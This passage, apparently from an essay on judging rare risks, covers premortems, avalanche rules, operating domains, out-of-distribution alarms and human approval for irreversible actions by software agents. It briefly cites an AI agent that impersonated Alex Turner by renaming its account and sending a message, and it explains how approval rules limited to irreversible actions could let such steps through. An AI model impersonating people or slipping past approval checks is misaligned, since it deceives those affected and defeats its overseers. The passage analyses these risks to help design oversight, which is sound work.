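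Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, tested whether calibration training improves performance on other tasks. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A short course may therefore be worth giving, but doing well on it doesn't guarantee good judgement on a different kind of problem.

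Evidence from real forecasts is more encouraging. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts of world events 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained forecasters. The training also covered other skills, including the use of reference classes, so the improvement can't be credited to calibration practice alone. Most of the questions were about familiar kinds of event, such as elections and conflicts, and the answers came soon enough for people to learn from them.

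### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is a way to look for dangers missing from a list. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed disastrously. Everyone writes down possible reasons, and the team discusses them. Gary Klein, who devised the technique, hoped it would let people raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

The idea draws on research into how people explain events. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. The study did not check these reasons against the causes of real failures, so it does not show that the extra reasons were good ones.

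Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and had them review it using different methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other methods did, including listing its weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful if the team was overconfident, but a method that made people pessimistic about every plan would also lower it. A better test would use plans whose results the researchers already knew and check whether confidence fell most for those that had failed.

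A premortem may be worth an hour before a company gives a software agent a new job. It could lead someone to ask what happens if a supplier changes its bank details. But it will miss failures that nobody on the team thinks of, and one vivid suggestion may get too much attention. A premortem is better for finding things to check than for revising a probability.

### Practising on simulated outcomes

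Simulated experience lets people watch outcomes instead of reading a probability. In the example of the friend who walked the same path 50 times without meeting a dangerous snake, a computer could simulate 100 such friends, each facing a 1% risk per walk. The walker would see that about 61 of them never met a dangerous snake, and she may learn more about a clean record from this than from the formula.

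In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave participants seven well-known probability problems that people often get wrong. Participants answered both by reasoning and after watching simulated outcomes. Simulation made them more accurate, including those with good statistical training. In a second experiment, people made better inferences about investments when they could simulate the results than when they had only a statistical description.

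Some participants found the problems unfamiliar, but the researchers knew the correct probabilities and built them into the simulation. If a simulation misrepresents the world, people will learn the wrong lesson from it just as vividly. When a danger is new to everyone, a simulation can still show the range of results that different assumptions would produce.

### Simple rules for avalanche terrain

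A rule can stop people from relying on their judgement when it is likely to be poor. Some avalanche courses teach skiers to count warning signs, such as recent avalanches or rapid warming, and turn back if there are too many. The count is the same whether or not a skier knows the slope, so it may keep her from feeling safe just because the slope is familiar.

In *An Evaluation of Rule-Based Decision Tools for Travel in Avalanche Terrain*, McCammon and Hägeli (2007) compared several decision rules for avalanche terrain with records of past accidents. They found that the rules would have prevented most of the accidents if the victims had followed them. This finding assumes that skiers would notice the warning signs and obey the rules, both of which are easier with hindsight.

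A rule also makes people give up trips that would have been safe. Suppose skiers make 100,000 trips, of which 20 end in an accident, and a rule would have prevented 16 of these:

| Share of safe trips the rule forbids | Accidents prevented | Safe trips given up | Safe trips given up per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | about 10,000 | about 625 |
| 40% | 16 | about 40,000 | about 2,500 |

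As with McCammon's earlier study, accident records alone can't show which row is more accurate. A skier might accept the first rule but ignore the second. A rule prevents accidents only if people follow it, so the number of trips it forbids also affects how many lives it saves.

### Limiting where a system works

The remaining remedies change the machine or the way a company uses it. The simplest is to keep the system out of unfamiliar conditions. Engineers define its operating domain, the conditions in which it is designed and tested to work, and widen it in stages. A driverless taxi might start on mapped streets in dry weather, then drive in rain, and later on motorways.

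There is good evidence that a driverless car can be safe within such limits. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo employees wrote the study. It didn't compare cars with and without the limits, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the limits.

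Each new stage needs its own evidence, which can take a very long time to collect. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers do. This again applies the 3/n rule, here to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company then moves its cars to a snowy city, the miles they drove in the desert are little evidence of how they handle ice.

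Companies therefore have to judge each stage by more common events, such as hard braking or minor collisions. These give earlier warnings, but they help only if they are linked to serious accidents. A stage can also go well without testing the problem that matters, just as small power cuts hadn't prepared Waymo for the large one in San Francisco.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A system can't stay inside its operating domain unless something detects when it is leaving. For rain or location, a sensor or map may be enough. For less obvious changes, engineers can add an alarm that measures how much an input differs from the training data and goes off when the difference is too large.

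Such alarms can miss things that anyone would find strange. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, so an alarm that relied on those probabilities would not have gone off.

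An alarm that checks one input at a time can also miss a gradual change that is obvious across many inputs. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight for this reason. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct individual results while other staff monitor the system's performance over weeks. Suppose the software normally flags 5% of scans, but this month it flags 80 out of 1,000 instead of the expected 50. Chance would usually shift the total by only about seven, so something has probably changed. A radiologist who saw only 20 of those scans would expect one or two flags at either rate, so they wouldn't notice the change.

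This arrangement is a proposal rather than the result of a trial, and Gaube and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. The total also can't show whether, for example, the software is getting worse or the hospital is seeing more patients with head injuries.

### When stopping is the safe choice

Once an alarm goes off, the system needs something to do. A common answer is to stop and wait for help, which is safer than relying on a person to take over within seconds. But stopping has its own costs. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the system should stop when

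p × harm avoided by stopping > harm caused by stopping

If hitting something would be 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. On a foggy motorway, where another car could hit it from behind, a needless stop might be ten times worse, so the threshold would rise to 10%.

Designers who worry about needless stops can make a system too slow to react. Uber's test car in the 2018 Tempe crash had a one-second delay before emergency action because the company was concerned about false alarms. The system detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left about 0.2 seconds to act.

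A manoeuvre meant to make a car safe can cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been much safer. In the San Francisco power cut, by contrast, cars caused trouble by staying still and blocking traffic.

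No single action is safe in every situation. A software agent doing office work can usually stop halfway through a job with little harm, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Designers therefore need to choose a safe response for each situation, and they can overlook some situations, just as an analyst can leave a branch off a fault tree.

### Asking a person before actions that can't be undone

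Software agents can often stop without danger, so a company may let them work alone until they are about to do something irreversible, such as deleting a backup or sending money abroad. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are irreversible. If each check takes two minutes, checking every action takes about 333 hours, while checking only the irreversible ones takes just over three. The overseer could instead spend ten minutes on each irreversible action and finish in about 17 hours.

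The main difficulty is deciding which actions should require a person's approval. For the agent that impersonated Alex Turner, the two that mattered were renaming its account and sending a message. An overseer who approved only messages would have seen the message but, without knowing about the renaming, might have thought it harmless. If only irreversible actions had required approval, the agent could still have renamed its account without it, because the change was easy to reverse. Requiring approval for every action that affects other people or systems would have covered both actions and still spared the overseer dozens of harmless requests.

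Such a rule gives the overseer more time, but it doesn't make her better at recognising a new kind of danger. She may also become less careful if nearly every request turns out to be harmless. Delaying or limiting the action itself brings the clearest gain. If a company holds a payment to a new account for a day, it can still cancel the payment after the real supplier calls to complain, even if the person who approved it noticed nothing wrong.

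### Whether AI forecasters can help

An overseer could also ask AI models how risky a new situation is. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions about future events, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a modest difference. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that superforecasters were more accurate than the best models of the time. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to how today's models compare with people.

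A newer model may still perform poorly where there are few past cases. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated. In the 2024 study, the 12 models leaned towards "yes", although "yes" and "no" outcomes were about equally common. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the answers of all 12 would reduce the typical error by only 10%.

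A model's record on ordinary questions can't establish how well it judges rare disasters, for the same reason a person's can't. Models may be more useful for finding similar cases or suggesting causes of failure that a team has missed. If a model suggests that ice could jam both of a cable car's brakes, an engineer can test whether that's possible, even if nobody can check the model's estimate of how often it will happen.
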